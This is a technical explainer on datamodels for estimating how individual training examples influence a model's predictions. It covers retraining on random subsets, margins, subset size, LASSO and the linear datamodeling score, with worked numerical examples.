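# Datamodels: estimating the influence of training examples by retraining, and the cost of choosing training data this way

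## What a datamodel estimates

A datamodel is a statistical model that takes a list of the examples used to train a machine-learning model and predicts how that model will behave on one chosen input. Ilyas, Park and colleagues at MIT introduced the idea in *Datamodels* (2022). The method belongs to training data attribution, the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data.

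A datamodel estimates what output a model would have given on an input if certain training examples had been absent. This is useful because training sets are now too large for anyone to check, and data scraped from the web contains wrong labels and outliers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) argues that improving a model therefore increasingly means finding the particular examples that shaped a prediction.

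An image classifier, for example, is trained on photographs that each have a label such as "dog" or "ship". The learning algorithm produces a model by starting from random parameters, working through the photographs in small batches, and adjusting the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The random seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the batches, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models. These models usually have similar overall accuracy but often give different answers on individual photographs. The output on an input x after training on a set S, written f(x; S), is therefore random, and the counterfactual question is about its average.

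### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to measure how training example i affects a model's output on x is to train once on the full set and once without i, then compare the two outputs. Doing this for every example is called leave-one-out retraining. For a set of d examples it takes C·d training runs, where C is the number of repeats with fresh seeds needed to average out the randomness.

C makes the method infeasible because averaging reduces noise slowly, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, put the total on the order of d/σ² runs, where d is the number of training examples and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate. The estimate here is of how much one training example changes the probability of a correct answer. For 50,000 examples and a σ below 0.1, they arrive at millions of runs. A σ of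 0.1 is ten percentage points, which is still coarse. They searched ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, for training images that the models had memorised and that also shifted accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. They found such a training image for only 2.92% of the test images. Most effects are smaller than that. Feldman and Zhang give no figure for a smaller σ, but their formula, taken at face value with a constant of one, gives 500 million runs for a σ of 0.01 on the same 50,000 examples.

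In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), Nguyen, Seo and Oh measured how small one example's effect is compared with the noise between training runs. To make it practical to retrain without each image in turn, they used only 150 training images of handwritten digits and 500 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a small network from ten random starting points with and without each image, took five late snapshots of each run, and tested whether the effect on each test image differed from zero. The average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10, while an effect usually counts as detectable only below 0.05. The variation in the effect between runs was often larger than its average size. Fixing the starting point and varying only the order of the batches lowered the average p-value to 0.025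 for the digits, but only to 0.487 for CIFAR-10. A single image makes up a far larger share of these training sets than it would in practice, so the results, if anything, overstate how well leave-one-out retraining detects an example's effect.

Single examples still have an effect, but measuring it one example at a time takes many training runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and compared the predicted effect of removing single examples with the outcome of real retraining. The correlation was close to zero on individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

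### Learning the map from subsets to outputs

Ilyas and colleagues changed the purpose of each training run, using it as one data point in a supervised learning problem. For a fixed target example x, learning algorithm and pool of d candidate training examples, training on any subset of the pool yields some output on x. This defines a function from subsets to outputs. There are 2^d subsets, too many to train on them all, but one can sample the function by repeatedly drawing a random subset, training on it and recording the output on x. The samples form a dataset whose inputs are subsets and whose labels are the outputs of retrained models, and one can then fit a simple function to it. Engineers call this approach surrogate modelling and use it when a process is too complicated to analyse and an approximation is enough.

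A training run on a random half of the pool also gives much more information for the compute it uses than a leave-one-out run. Each of the d examples is either in the half or left out, so a single run gives weak evidence about all of them, while a leave-one-out run gives evidence about only one.

The fitted function never looks at the photographs themselves. Its input is the inclusion vector 1_S, a list of d zeros and ones with a one wherever the subset S contains the corresponding example. For a pool of five, the subset made up of the first, third and fourth examples has the inclusion vector (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). A datamodel is any function that takes such a vector and predicts the output on x. Ilyas and colleagues mostly used the simplest one, a linear function:

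g(S) = θ·1_S + θ₀

Here θ is a list of d weights, one for each example in the pool, and θ₀ is a constant. The dot product adds the weights of the examples in the subset, so the prediction for the subset above is θ₁ + θ₃ + θ₄ + θ₀. A weight of 0.2 on example j means that adding j to a subset raises the predicted output by 0.2. Removing a group of examples from the pool lowers the prediction by the sum of their weights.

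A linear datamodel assumes that example j adds the same amount to the output whatever else is in the subset, but real training data need not behave this way. Suppose a model classifies x correctly whenever its training subset contains at least one of two near-identical photographs, and the output is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Leave-one-out retraining from the full pool gives both photographs an influence of zero, because the other is still in the pool when either is removed. A linear datamodel fitted by plain least squares to random halves of a large pool gives each a weight of 0.5, with θ₀ at 0.25. Unlike leave-one-out, this shows that the photographs matter, but the predictions for neither, one and both are 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, when the true values are 0, 1 and 1. The weights also depend on the size of the random subsets. If each subset held 90% of the pool, each photograph would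 get a weight of only 0.1, because the other would nearly always be present. A weight is therefore an average effect over a particular kind of random subset, and can't be interpreted without knowing which kind was used.

A linear datamodel also can't represent the opposite case, examples that help only in combination. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fitted datamodels that allow for such interactions between groups of training data. On a model fine-tuned to learn factual associations, their datamodel explained 66.8% of the variance in outputs on unseen subsets, while a linear one still explained 57.9%. Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have very little justification for expecting linearity. They kept the linear form because it closely predicted the outputs of their image classifiers.

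### One learning algorithm, one target example

Each label in the fitting data comes from a different model trained with a different seed, and a least-squares fit averages over these models. A datamodel therefore describes the learning algorithm rather than any one model it produced. If a deployed classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, a datamodel can show what classifiers trained that way tend to do, but this may not explain that classifier's mistake. The average behavior is more useful for decisions about data, because the next model will have a new seed anyway.

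*f-INE* (2025) reports that three common methods for computing influence from a single trained model give inconsistent scores when only the shuffling of the data changes.

A training example can also affect a model's outputs in ways their average doesn't show. In a toy regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example moved the average output the most, while removing a different one changed the distribution of outputs the most. Removing the second example shifted the mean only modestly but made the retrained models disagree far more. A datamodel fitted to average outputs would rank that example low.

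The weights are also specific to one target example. A training photograph of a terrier may have a large positive weight for one test image of a dog, a negative weight for a test image of a cat, and a weight near zero for a ship. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues fitted a separate datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images and each of the 50,000 training images. Retraining takes most of the computation, and each retrained model's output can be recorded on every target, so a single pool of retrained models served all 60,000.

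A drawback of sharing the pool is that the datamodels of similar targets tend to have errors in the same direction. A run that happens to do unusually well on one picture of a dog, for example, will probably do well on other pictures of dogs. Ilyas and colleagues list this as something to improve, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same observation about the retraining runs used to test attribution methods. The problem matters most when someone adds up weights over many similar targets, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

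### Earlier ways of estimating influence

Statisticians studied the influence of single data points long before deep learning. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits leave-one-out testing to a 1977 paper by R. Dennis Cook. The influence function, which avoids the retraining, goes back to work by Frank Hampel in 1974. It uses calculus to work out how the trained parameters, and hence the output on the target, would shift if an example's weight in the loss were reduced slightly. Koh and Liang applied it to modern models in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The method needs only one trained model, but its derivation assumes that the loss has a single best solution and that training has reached it. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024)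 calls the resulting connection to actual retraining tenuous.

Other researchers used game theory to value each training example. In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) rejected the leave-one-out difference because it fails the conditions they set for a fair valuation. They used the Shapley value instead, which averages an example's contribution over subsets of the rest of the data. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* that computing it exactly often takes exponential time. The Shapley value also gives each example a single number for its contribution to the model's overall performance, whereas a datamodel gives it a separate number for each target.

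The method closest to datamodels is the one Feldman and Zhang used to avoid millions of training runs. They trained 4,000 models on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 (2,000 for ImageNet). For each pair of a training and a test example, they took the accuracy on the test example among models trained with the training example and subtracted the accuracy among those trained without it. Because all pairs share the same models, the number of runs needed for a given precision does not grow with the size of the training set. The resulting scores are not quite leave-one-out effects, because the rest of the training data varies from run to run, as it does for datamodel weights. Ilyas and colleagues show that, when the subsets are random halves of the training set, the scores are a rescaled version of one kind of linear datamodel. Datamodels differ mainly in that they aim to predict the output for a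 whole training subset, so they can be checked against subsets not used to fit them.

### Explaining a prediction and choosing data

People want the weights for two purposes, and a set of weights can be good enough for one and useless for the other.

To explain a prediction, one looks at the few training examples with the largest weights for that target. On CIFAR-10 these tend to be pictures that look like the target, and sometimes they are nearly the same picture. Ilyas and colleagues showed annotators each test image beside its ten highest-weighted training images, and for roughly 10% of the test set more than half of the annotators judged that a training image came from the same scene. That is a useful discovery about a benchmark whose test images are supposed to be new to the model. It required only that the top of the list be right. Thousands of sloppy weights further down would have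 done no harm. (Whether such lists help people understand a model is less clear, and Ilyas and colleagues say it would take studies with human users to establish.)

Choosing training data requires much more. One combines the weights over many targets that represent the task, ranks the entire pool and keeps the top part. The order then matters down to the cut-off, which will often fall among examples whose weights are small and hard to tell from noise. The chosen subset is also very different from the random ones used to fit the datamodel, because it was picked for its extreme predicted output. And the linear form cannot represent redundancy between two examples. In the invented case of the near-identical photographs, both have a weight of 0.5, so selecting by weight takes both, and the second uses up a place without adding anything.

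## Building a datamodel: subsets, retraining and regression

How good the weights are depends on how one builds the datamodel, because the same retrained models can yield quite different weights.

### The procedure

Given a learning algorithm, a candidate pool of d examples and a set of target examples, Ilyas and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random subset containing a fraction α of the pool, and write down its inclusion vector.
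2. Train a model from scratch on that subset, with a fresh random seed.
3. Run the trained model on every target example and record its output on each.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are m runs.
5. For each target, fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded outputs from the inclusion vectors. Its coefficients are the weights.
6. Tune the regression's penalty, a term that holds the weights down, by checking which strength best predicts the outputs of runs held out of the fit. Then refit on all m runs.

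The models can be deleted once their outputs are recorded, because steps 5 and 6 use only two tables, one with each run's inclusion vector and the other with each run's output on every target. Ilyas and colleagues published both tables, which take up 49 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5. Anyone who deletes the models has to choose the targets first, because a new target requires an output from every model.

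*DsDm* and *DataMIL*, two later works on choosing training data, start from the same method. *DsDm* (2024) calls it data regression and notes that with enough runs it yields the true weights of the linear datamodel, but that collecting the runs takes a lot of compute. Ilyas and colleagues give every subset exactly αd examples. *DataMIL* (2025), which applies datamodels to robots that learn from demonstrations, instead includes each example independently with probability 1/2, so the subset size varies slightly. For a pool of 50,000, it is nearly always between 24,600 and 25,400. This small difference changes what some of the estimates mean, as a small example below will show.

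Training from scratch in step 2 makes the method slow. Feldman and Zhang tried a faster approach, in which they trained one network on the full dataset, froze all but its last layer, and retrained that layer on each random subset. This failed completely at detecting memorised examples and gave much worse influence estimates. They concluded that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers, which in this experiment had already learned from the examples each subset was supposed to leave out.

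A target can also be a member of the candidate pool. A network trained on a photograph has often memorised its label, so the effect of including the photograph in the subset would outweigh the effects of all the other examples. Ilyas and colleagues therefore fit the datamodel for such a target only to the runs that left it out, which is half of the runs when α = 0.5.

### Recording margins instead of right and wrong

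Recording only whether a classifier got the target right, as a 1 or a 0, discards how confident each model was. Ilyas and colleagues also found that over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images were classified correctly in every run or incorrectly in every run. For these images the regression has no variation to fit, so every weight comes out as zero, even though the models learned their answers from some of the training data.

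They chose the margin instead, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for a wrong class. A positive margin means a correct answer. Classifiers usually convert raw scores into probabilities so that the difference between two scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A margin of 3 therefore means that the correct class gets about 20 times the probability of the runner-up, and a margin of 6 means about 400 times. Models with these two margins are both right and give the correct class a probability close to 1, but the margin still distinguishes them.

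Ilyas and colleagues compared four candidate outputs: correctness, the probability of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss (which classifiers are usually trained to minimise) and the margin. They trained 200 models on one fixed random subset, changing only the seed. For each test image, they then tested whether the 200 values of each output followed a normal distribution, the bell curve that textbook least squares assumes for noise. For all except the margin, the test rejected normality on almost every image. The p-values for the margin were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for normally distributed outputs.

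Ilyas and colleagues call this test a heuristic and say that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regression to work. The test measures only the noise between seeds. A linear datamodel also needs the average output to behave like a sum of separate effects of the training examples. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) used this requirement to give a different reason to prefer margins in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*.

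The argument starts from the idea that a model classifies an image correctly once it has seen enough related training examples. The probability of a correct answer then follows an S-shaped curve as related examples are added, flat when there are very few, steep in the middle, and flat again when there are plenty. In an invented example, six training photographs are related to the image. The log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being right and the probability of being wrong) are −4 with none of the six and rise by 2 with each one added. With all six, the probability is 0.9997. Removing one lowers it by 0.002, so the single effects of four photographs add up to less than 0.01, but removing four together lowers the probability to 0.5. The single effects do add up exactly in log-odds, which fall by 2 when one photograph is removed and by 8 when four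 are.

Saunshi and colleagues prove both parts of this in general form. If the S-curve is so steep that it becomes a threshold, the effect of deleting a group on the probability can exceed the sum of the single effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group. On the log-odds scale, the group effect equals the sum, but this follows directly from their assumption that the log-odds rise linearly with the number of related examples. The result shows how margins could add up where probabilities do not, but it doesn't show that real networks follow the assumed curve. Their log-odds also compare the correct class with all the others combined, which is slightly different from the margin.

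They tested real margins on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images without fitting any datamodels. They trained pairs of models on subsets with a known overlap and measured how the agreement between the two margins fell as the overlap shrank. If the effects of training examples add up, the part of the agreement that comes from the training data falls in proportion to the overlap, and a faster fall indicates interactions between examples. For almost half of the images, the estimated share of the output that even the best linear datamodel would miss was below 10%. The fit was worst for images with an average margin near zero, which some models classify correctly and others don't. Part of that pattern comes from the measure, which divides the error by the average squared margin, so an image with a large average margin gets a low score even if its variation from subset to subset is not linear at all.

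Margins exist only for classifiers. *DsDm* uses the model's loss on the target as its output, and *DataMIL* uses a measure of the robot's performance. The results on margins may not hold for these outputs, and the CIFAR-10 test gives some reason for caution about loss in particular.

### How large the subsets should be

Changing α changes the quantity that the weights estimate as well as the precision of the estimate. In the earlier case of two near-identical photographs, either one is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. If each example in the pool enters the subset independently with probability α, adding the first photograph raises the output by 1 when the second is absent, which happens with probability 1 − α, and has no effect when the second is present. Its average effect is therefore 1 − α. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, under independent inclusion and for any α, an example's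 least-squares weight equals its average effect, so each photograph gets a weight of 1 − α. The constant θ₀ is α².

| α | Weight of each duplicate | Predicted output with neither, one, both | Predicted loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01, 0.91, 1.81 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56, 0.81, 1.06 | 0.5 |
| True values | | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The predictions are most accurate for the subsets that are common at each α. When α is 0.1, 81% of subsets contain neither duplicate and 18% contain exactly one, and the datamodel is nearly right about both cases. It is badly wrong about subsets with both duplicates, but these make up only 1% of the runs. When α is 0.75, most subsets contain both duplicates, and the prediction for subsets with neither is the worst. The total is correct at α = 0.5 only because there happen to be two duplicates.

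The choice of α matters far more for larger groups of duplicates. By the same calculation, each of ten duplicates gets a weight of (1 − α)⁹, the probability that the other nine are all absent. That is 0.39 at α = 0.1 and 0.002 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.75 it is about four millionths, too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic number of retraining runs. A datamodel built from large subsets would therefore show no sign that the group matters, although removing all ten would lose the full benefit of 1.

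Ilyas and colleagues also found that datamodels with a low α pick up the effects of large groups of training examples, and that a high α suits the effects of small groups. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the highest-weighted training images at α = 0.1 included a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel at α = 0.5 missed, as expected from the calculation. For other test images, the datamodel with the higher α found similar pictures that the one with the lower α missed.

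Ilyas and colleagues also checked the pattern in a simulation. The model was a linear regression trained on 125 data points with 150 binary features, each present in between 10% and 50% of the points. They fitted datamodels from a million random subsets, removed all the points that shared a feature, and compared the real change in the outputs with the predicted one. The rarer the feature, the higher the α at which the predictions correlated best with the real changes.

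Datamodels need a high α to identify small groups of influential examples, even though a training example with no duplicates has the same average effect at any α. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that when subsets are small, so many examples are missing at once that the regression spreads weight over a large group and can't isolate the few that matter. A high α also helps with examples that work only in combination. If two photographs help a target only when both are present, each gets a weight of α, so at α = 0.1 the datamodel barely reflects their effect.

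Small subsets also produce worse models. The CIFAR-10 classifiers reached 93.0% accuracy when trained on the full pool, 89.6% on half of it and 71.6% on a tenth. On the satellite photographs that Ilyas and colleagues also used, accuracy fell from 33.8% with all the data to 14.7% with a fifth. A datamodel with a low α therefore describes classifiers much weaker than the one people usually want to understand or improve.

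The choice of α affects precision too, because estimating an example's effect requires runs with it and runs without it. Feldman and Zhang prove that the mean squared error of their influence estimates from m runs is at most about 1/(αm) + 1/((1 − α)m). For their 4,000 runs with 70% subsets, this bound corresponds to a typical error of at most 3.5 percentage points. The limit would have been 3.2 points with 50% subsets and 5.3 with 10% subsets. They chose 70% as a compromise, since larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the true leave-one-out effect. Ilyas and colleagues made up for the imbalance by training more models at the other values of α than at 0.5, so that each CIFAR-10 image was present in at least 150,000 runs and absent from at least 150,000 at every α they used.

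Sometimes nobody knows in advance at what size the training data starts to matter. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, met this problem when they planted doctored images in CIFAR-10 to make models misclassify certain test pictures. Removing up to half of the training data at random made no difference to the score of the wrong label. The score changed only when the subsets held somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data, so a datamodel with α = 0.75 would have had almost no variation to learn from. (They recorded a probability, which levels off in a way that a margin does not.)

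Lin and colleagues mixed the subset sizes by drawing an inclusion probability p for each run and then including each example with that probability. Because nearly all examples are present when p is high and nearly all are absent when it is low, the entries of the inclusion vector rise and fall together. This makes it hard for the regression to separate the effect of one example from the effect of having more data. To solve this, they replaced the ones and zeros in the vector. Up to a common factor, an example that is present counts as 1/p and an absent one as −1/(1 − p), so each entry averages zero at every p. They prove that the resulting weights, apart from a known constant, equal the average effect of each example across the whole mixture of sizes.

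If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, this average is the Shapley value, though Lin and colleagues have to keep p away from 0 and 1 because the rescaled entries become enormous there. In the invented case, two duplicates would each get a weight of 0.5 and ten would each get 0.1, so the group's total is the correct 1 either way. But removing one of ten duplicates has no effect, and its weight is still 0.1. Whatever the mixture of sizes, a single weight per example cannot correctly predict both the effect of removing one duplicate and the effect of removing all of them.

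### From recorded outputs to weights

A pool of four is enough to see what the regression does. Suppose that examples A, B, C and D have effects of 2, 1, 0 and −1 on a target, that the effects add up without noise, and that the output with no training data is 0. With α = 0.5 there are six possible subsets:

| Subset | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

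We can calculate the effect of each example by combining the outputs of several runs. Adding the outputs for AB and AC and subtracting the output for BC gives twice the effect of A. The result is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so A has an effect of 2. The other runs then give effects of 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D. A least-squares fit without a constant gives the same four weights.

The simpler method, which Feldman and Zhang used, is a difference of means. The three runs with A output 3, 2 and 1, which average 2, and the three without it output 1, 0 and −1, which average 0, so the score for A is 2. The same calculation gives 2/3 for B, −2/3 for C and −2 for D. The ranking is correct, but C gets a negative score even though it has no effect.

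This happens because every subset has exactly two members, so including C always means leaving out another example. The difference of means subtracts the average of the other three examples' values from each example's own value. For C that average is (2 + 1 − 1)/3, or 2/3, so C scores −2/3. If a separate coin flip had decided whether to include each example, the differences of means over all sixteen possible subsets would have been 2, 1, 0 and −1.

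Fixing the subset size causes a similar ambiguity in a regression with a constant θ₀, such as the one Ilyas and colleagues use. Adding 1 to all four weights and subtracting 2 from the constant leaves every prediction for a subset of two unchanged. The data therefore determine the differences between the weights but not their overall level. A penalty on the size of the weights largely settles the level by pulling the middle of their distribution towards zero. This is a sensible convention for a pool of 50,000 photographs in which most have little to do with the target. A weight of zero then means roughly that a photograph is no better or worse than a typical one, not that it is useless. The level doesn't affect the ranking, so it matters little for selecting a fixed number of examples.

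Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for random halves of a pool of n examples, the least-squares weights for predicting correctness become proportional to the differences of means as the number of runs grows without limit. Their lemma codes inclusion as +1 and exclusion as −1, so each weight is about half of its example's difference. To make this relation exact, the published version multiplies the weights by 1 + 2/n, but working through the case of fixed-size subsets gives n/(n − 1). These factors are 1.5 and 1.33 for the pool of four, and both are practically 1 for 50,000 examples.

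With a limited number of runs, the difference of means and least squares can give different results. Suppose the only runs are AB, AC, BC and BD. The outputs with B are 3, 1 and 0, an average of 4/3, and the only output without B is 2, so B scores −2/3. C scores 0, because its runs average 1.5 with and without it. The difference of means therefore ranks B below C, although B is more helpful, because B shared a run with D, the harmful example. Least squares accounts for the other examples in each run and recovers 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the same four runs.

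### The penalty

Real outputs are noisy, which causes a problem for least squares that did not appear in the small example. A datamodel for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 weights, each with its own error, and a prediction for half of the pool adds up 25,000 of these weights along with their errors. A textbook approximation for the extra squared error on new subsets is d/(m − d) times the variance of the noise, where d is the number of weights and m is the number of runs. It assumes that the true relationship is linear and the inclusions are close to independent. With 50,000 weights and 100,000 runs, the extra squared error is as large as the noise variance. With fewer runs than weights, least squares has no unique solution.

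Ilyas and colleagues therefore use LASSO, which looks for the weights θ and constant θ₀ that minimise

(1/m) Σᵢ (θ·1_{Sᵢ} + θ₀ − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

Here Sᵢ is the subset in run i and yᵢ is the output recorded from it. The first part is the average squared error. The second is a penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights multiplied by λ, which sets the penalty's strength. A weight therefore stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty is used on the assumption that most training examples have almost no effect on any particular target.

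Saunshi and colleagues worked out the penalty's exact effect when there are unlimited runs and each example enters independently. The penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ/(2α(1 − α)), and a weight smaller than that becomes exactly zero. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the amount is 0.02. In the invented case of ten duplicates, each had a weight of 0.002 at that α, so LASSO would set all ten weights to zero. With the same λ at α = 0.1, the amount is almost three times as large, but the duplicates have weights of 0.39 there, which would stay well above zero.

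The best value of λ differs from target to target, so Ilyas and colleagues chose it separately for each CIFAR-10 test image. They held back 50,000 runs, fitted a datamodel to the rest with each of 100 values between 0.0001 and 0.01, and kept the value with the lowest error on the held-back runs. They then refitted the datamodel with that value on all the runs. For the final evaluation, they used another 10,000 models that had not been used for fitting or tuning.

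Without the penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 training runs predicted the outputs on new subsets less accurately than datamodels fitted to 10,000 runs with a well-chosen penalty strength λ.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared LASSO with the difference of means, changing one thing at a time:

| Method | Runs | Output recorded | Rank correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 25,000 | Correctness | 0.028 | 0.529 |
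| Difference of means | 100,000 | Correctness | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| LASSO | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 | 0.724 |

The rank correlation is between predicted and real outputs, averaged over the test images. It is a harsh measure for correctness, which takes only two values and so has many ties. The AUC compares all the methods on the same task, predicting whether a retrained model gets the image right. It is the probability that a method gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen model that was right than to a randomly chosen one that was wrong, and guessing would score 0.5. Scores computed from margins did better on this task than scores computed from correctness, even though the task should favour the latter. Switching from correctness to margins improved the results more than quadrupling the number of runs did, and it requires no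 extra training because the same trained models supply both outputs.

None of these numbers is close to 1. The outputs come from individual models, whose seed noise no datamodel can predict, and 100,000 runs is a third of what Ilyas and colleagues used for their final datamodels at this α. (Averaging over seeds gives a far more flattering picture of the accuracy on new subsets.)

Lin and colleagues give a theoretical reason why LASSO needs so few runs. If only k of the N training examples affect the target, the number of runs needed for a given error grows in proportion to k log N. Plain least squares needs more runs than there are examples. In one experiment, they doctored 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Using about 12,500 models trained from scratch, their method found 54% of the doctored images, and 97% of the images it flagged were doctored. When they instead fine-tuned a model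 that had already trained on all the images, they found 87% with about 18,700 runs. A similar shortcut failed for Feldman and Zhang, but here the whole network could adjust to the subset, and the doctored images had a much stronger effect than ordinary ones.

LASSO works very well for doctored images, since a few examples account for the whole effect. An ordinary prediction may depend slightly on thousands of examples, and LASSO then discards real information by setting small weights to zero. Lin and colleagues extend their theory to cases where a few examples account for most of the effect, but the theory is little help when many examples in the pool each have a small influence.

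The right strength for the penalty also depends on what the weights are for. Ilyas and colleagues chose the λ that best predicts outputs. Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid false accusations, so they used a stronger penalty than is best for prediction and accepted missing some of the doctored images. They also added a decoy column to the regression for every training example, filled in by the same random procedure but unrelated to what the models trained on. Any weight on a decoy is due to chance, so the decoys' weights show how large a real weight must be to be credible. Ilyas and colleagues had no such check and list confidence intervals for the weights as future work.

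LASSO has a different drawback for choosing training data. It doesn't rank the examples it gives a weight of zero, which may be most of the pool for a single target. Summing the weights over many targets breaks many of these ties, but an example whose small benefits all fell below the threshold still totals zero, however many targets it helps.

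## Checking the weights against retraining

A datamodel makes predictions, so anyone with enough compute can test it by training more models. The easiest test uses new random subsets drawn the same way as those used to fit the datamodel. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) adapts this test to any method that scores training examples, by measuring how well the predicted ranking of the subsets' outputs matches the actual ranking. A harder test, counterfactual retraining, removes a group of examples chosen for their weights, trains again, and compares the change in the output with the predicted change. Of these tests, it is the closest to using the weights to choose training data.

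### Predicting outputs on new random subsets

Seed noise makes the output of one retrained model a poor standard for judging a prediction. Even the best possible prediction, the average output over many seeds, has a mean squared error on single runs equal to the variance between seeds. No datamodel can have a lower error, however many retraining runs were used to fit it.

On CIFAR-10, variation between random seeds sets a high floor on a datamodel's error in predicting single-run outputs. The experiments in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* trained ResNet-9, the same small image classifier that Ilyas and colleagues used, on 300 random halves of the data with 40 seeds each. For the median test image, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of subset, so even a perfect datamodel would explain only about 23% of the variance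 in single-run outputs.

Averaging R runs on each subset divides the seed variance by R. If λ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance, the correlation between a perfect prediction and the averaged outputs is 1/√(1 + λ/R). The table applies this formula to CIFAR-10 and to two language models from the same experiments: GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

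| Runs averaged per subset | CIFAR-10 (λ = 3.43) | GPT-2 (λ = 0.39) | BERT (λ = 0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 models on each held-out subset and compared the models' average margins with the datamodels' predictions. The correlation on CIFAR-10 was above 0.99. The rank correlation in the earlier comparison of fitting methods was only 0.320, mainly because that comparison used the outputs of single models.

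Averaging can't fully explain the correlation above 0.99, because by the formula even a perfect prediction for a typical CIFAR-10 image would reach only 0.983 after 100 runs. That correlation is computed over all the test images together, and some images have much larger margins than others whatever the subset. Suppose that the average margins of different images have a standard deviation of 3, and that the margin on any one image varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.5. A function that predicted each image's average margin and ignored the subset would then reach a correlation of 0.986.

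Correlations computed separately for each image are more informative. Ilyas and colleagues made plots for three random test images and found a strong linear relationship for each. The 0.320 is an average of such per-image correlations, so it also allows a rough estimate. If λ was 3.43 in that experiment too, and the outputs were roughly normally distributed, a perfect datamodel would have scored about 0.46, so the correlation with seed-averaged outputs would be about 0.7 (0.320/0.46). Those datamodels used 100,000 runs, and the final ones, with 300,000, should do better.

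### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the LDS to compare attribution methods, including their own, which computes scores from the gradients of a few trained models. Their procedure for one target example is:

1. Draw 100 random halves of the training set.
2. Train five models on each half and average their outputs on the target.
3. Predict the output for each half by adding up the method's scores for the examples in it.
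4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the averaged outputs.

The LDS is the average of this correlation over many targets, 2,000 in their experiments. They used the same 500 trained models for every target and method.

The earlier pool of four examples can show the calculation. Their true effects on the target are 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D. Suppose that an attribution method gives them scores of 3, 0, 1 and −1, and that the test uses five subsets:

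| Subset | AB | AC | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of scores | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rank of real output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank of sum | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24), or 0.8.

The method gets an LDS of 0.8 even though it wrongly puts C above B. Multiplying all its scores by 100 would not change the LDS, because only the order of the sums matters. So a high LDS doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size.

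A high LDS doesn't mean that the individual scores are right either, since each prediction adds up the scores of half the training set. Park and colleagues report that their gradient method can match the LDS of datamodels on CIFAR-10. Yet its scores, computed from 100 models, had an average rank correlation of only 0.26 with the datamodel weights, even among training examples with nonzero weights. Two methods can predict the results of training on random halves about equally well and still disagree about which examples matter most, which is a problem for anyone selecting examples by their scores.

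Park and colleagues describe datamodels as a kind of oracle for the LDS, because the regression fits the weights to the task that the score measures. With enough training runs, a datamodel should get a high LDS almost by construction. The score is more useful for judging methods that need less compute and do not use the retrained models.

### Correcting the LDS for noise and small samples

Seed noise lowers the LDS of every method. With the usual five models per subset, a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.98 for the BERT model. So a method's scores on two datasets may differ only because one training procedure is noisier.

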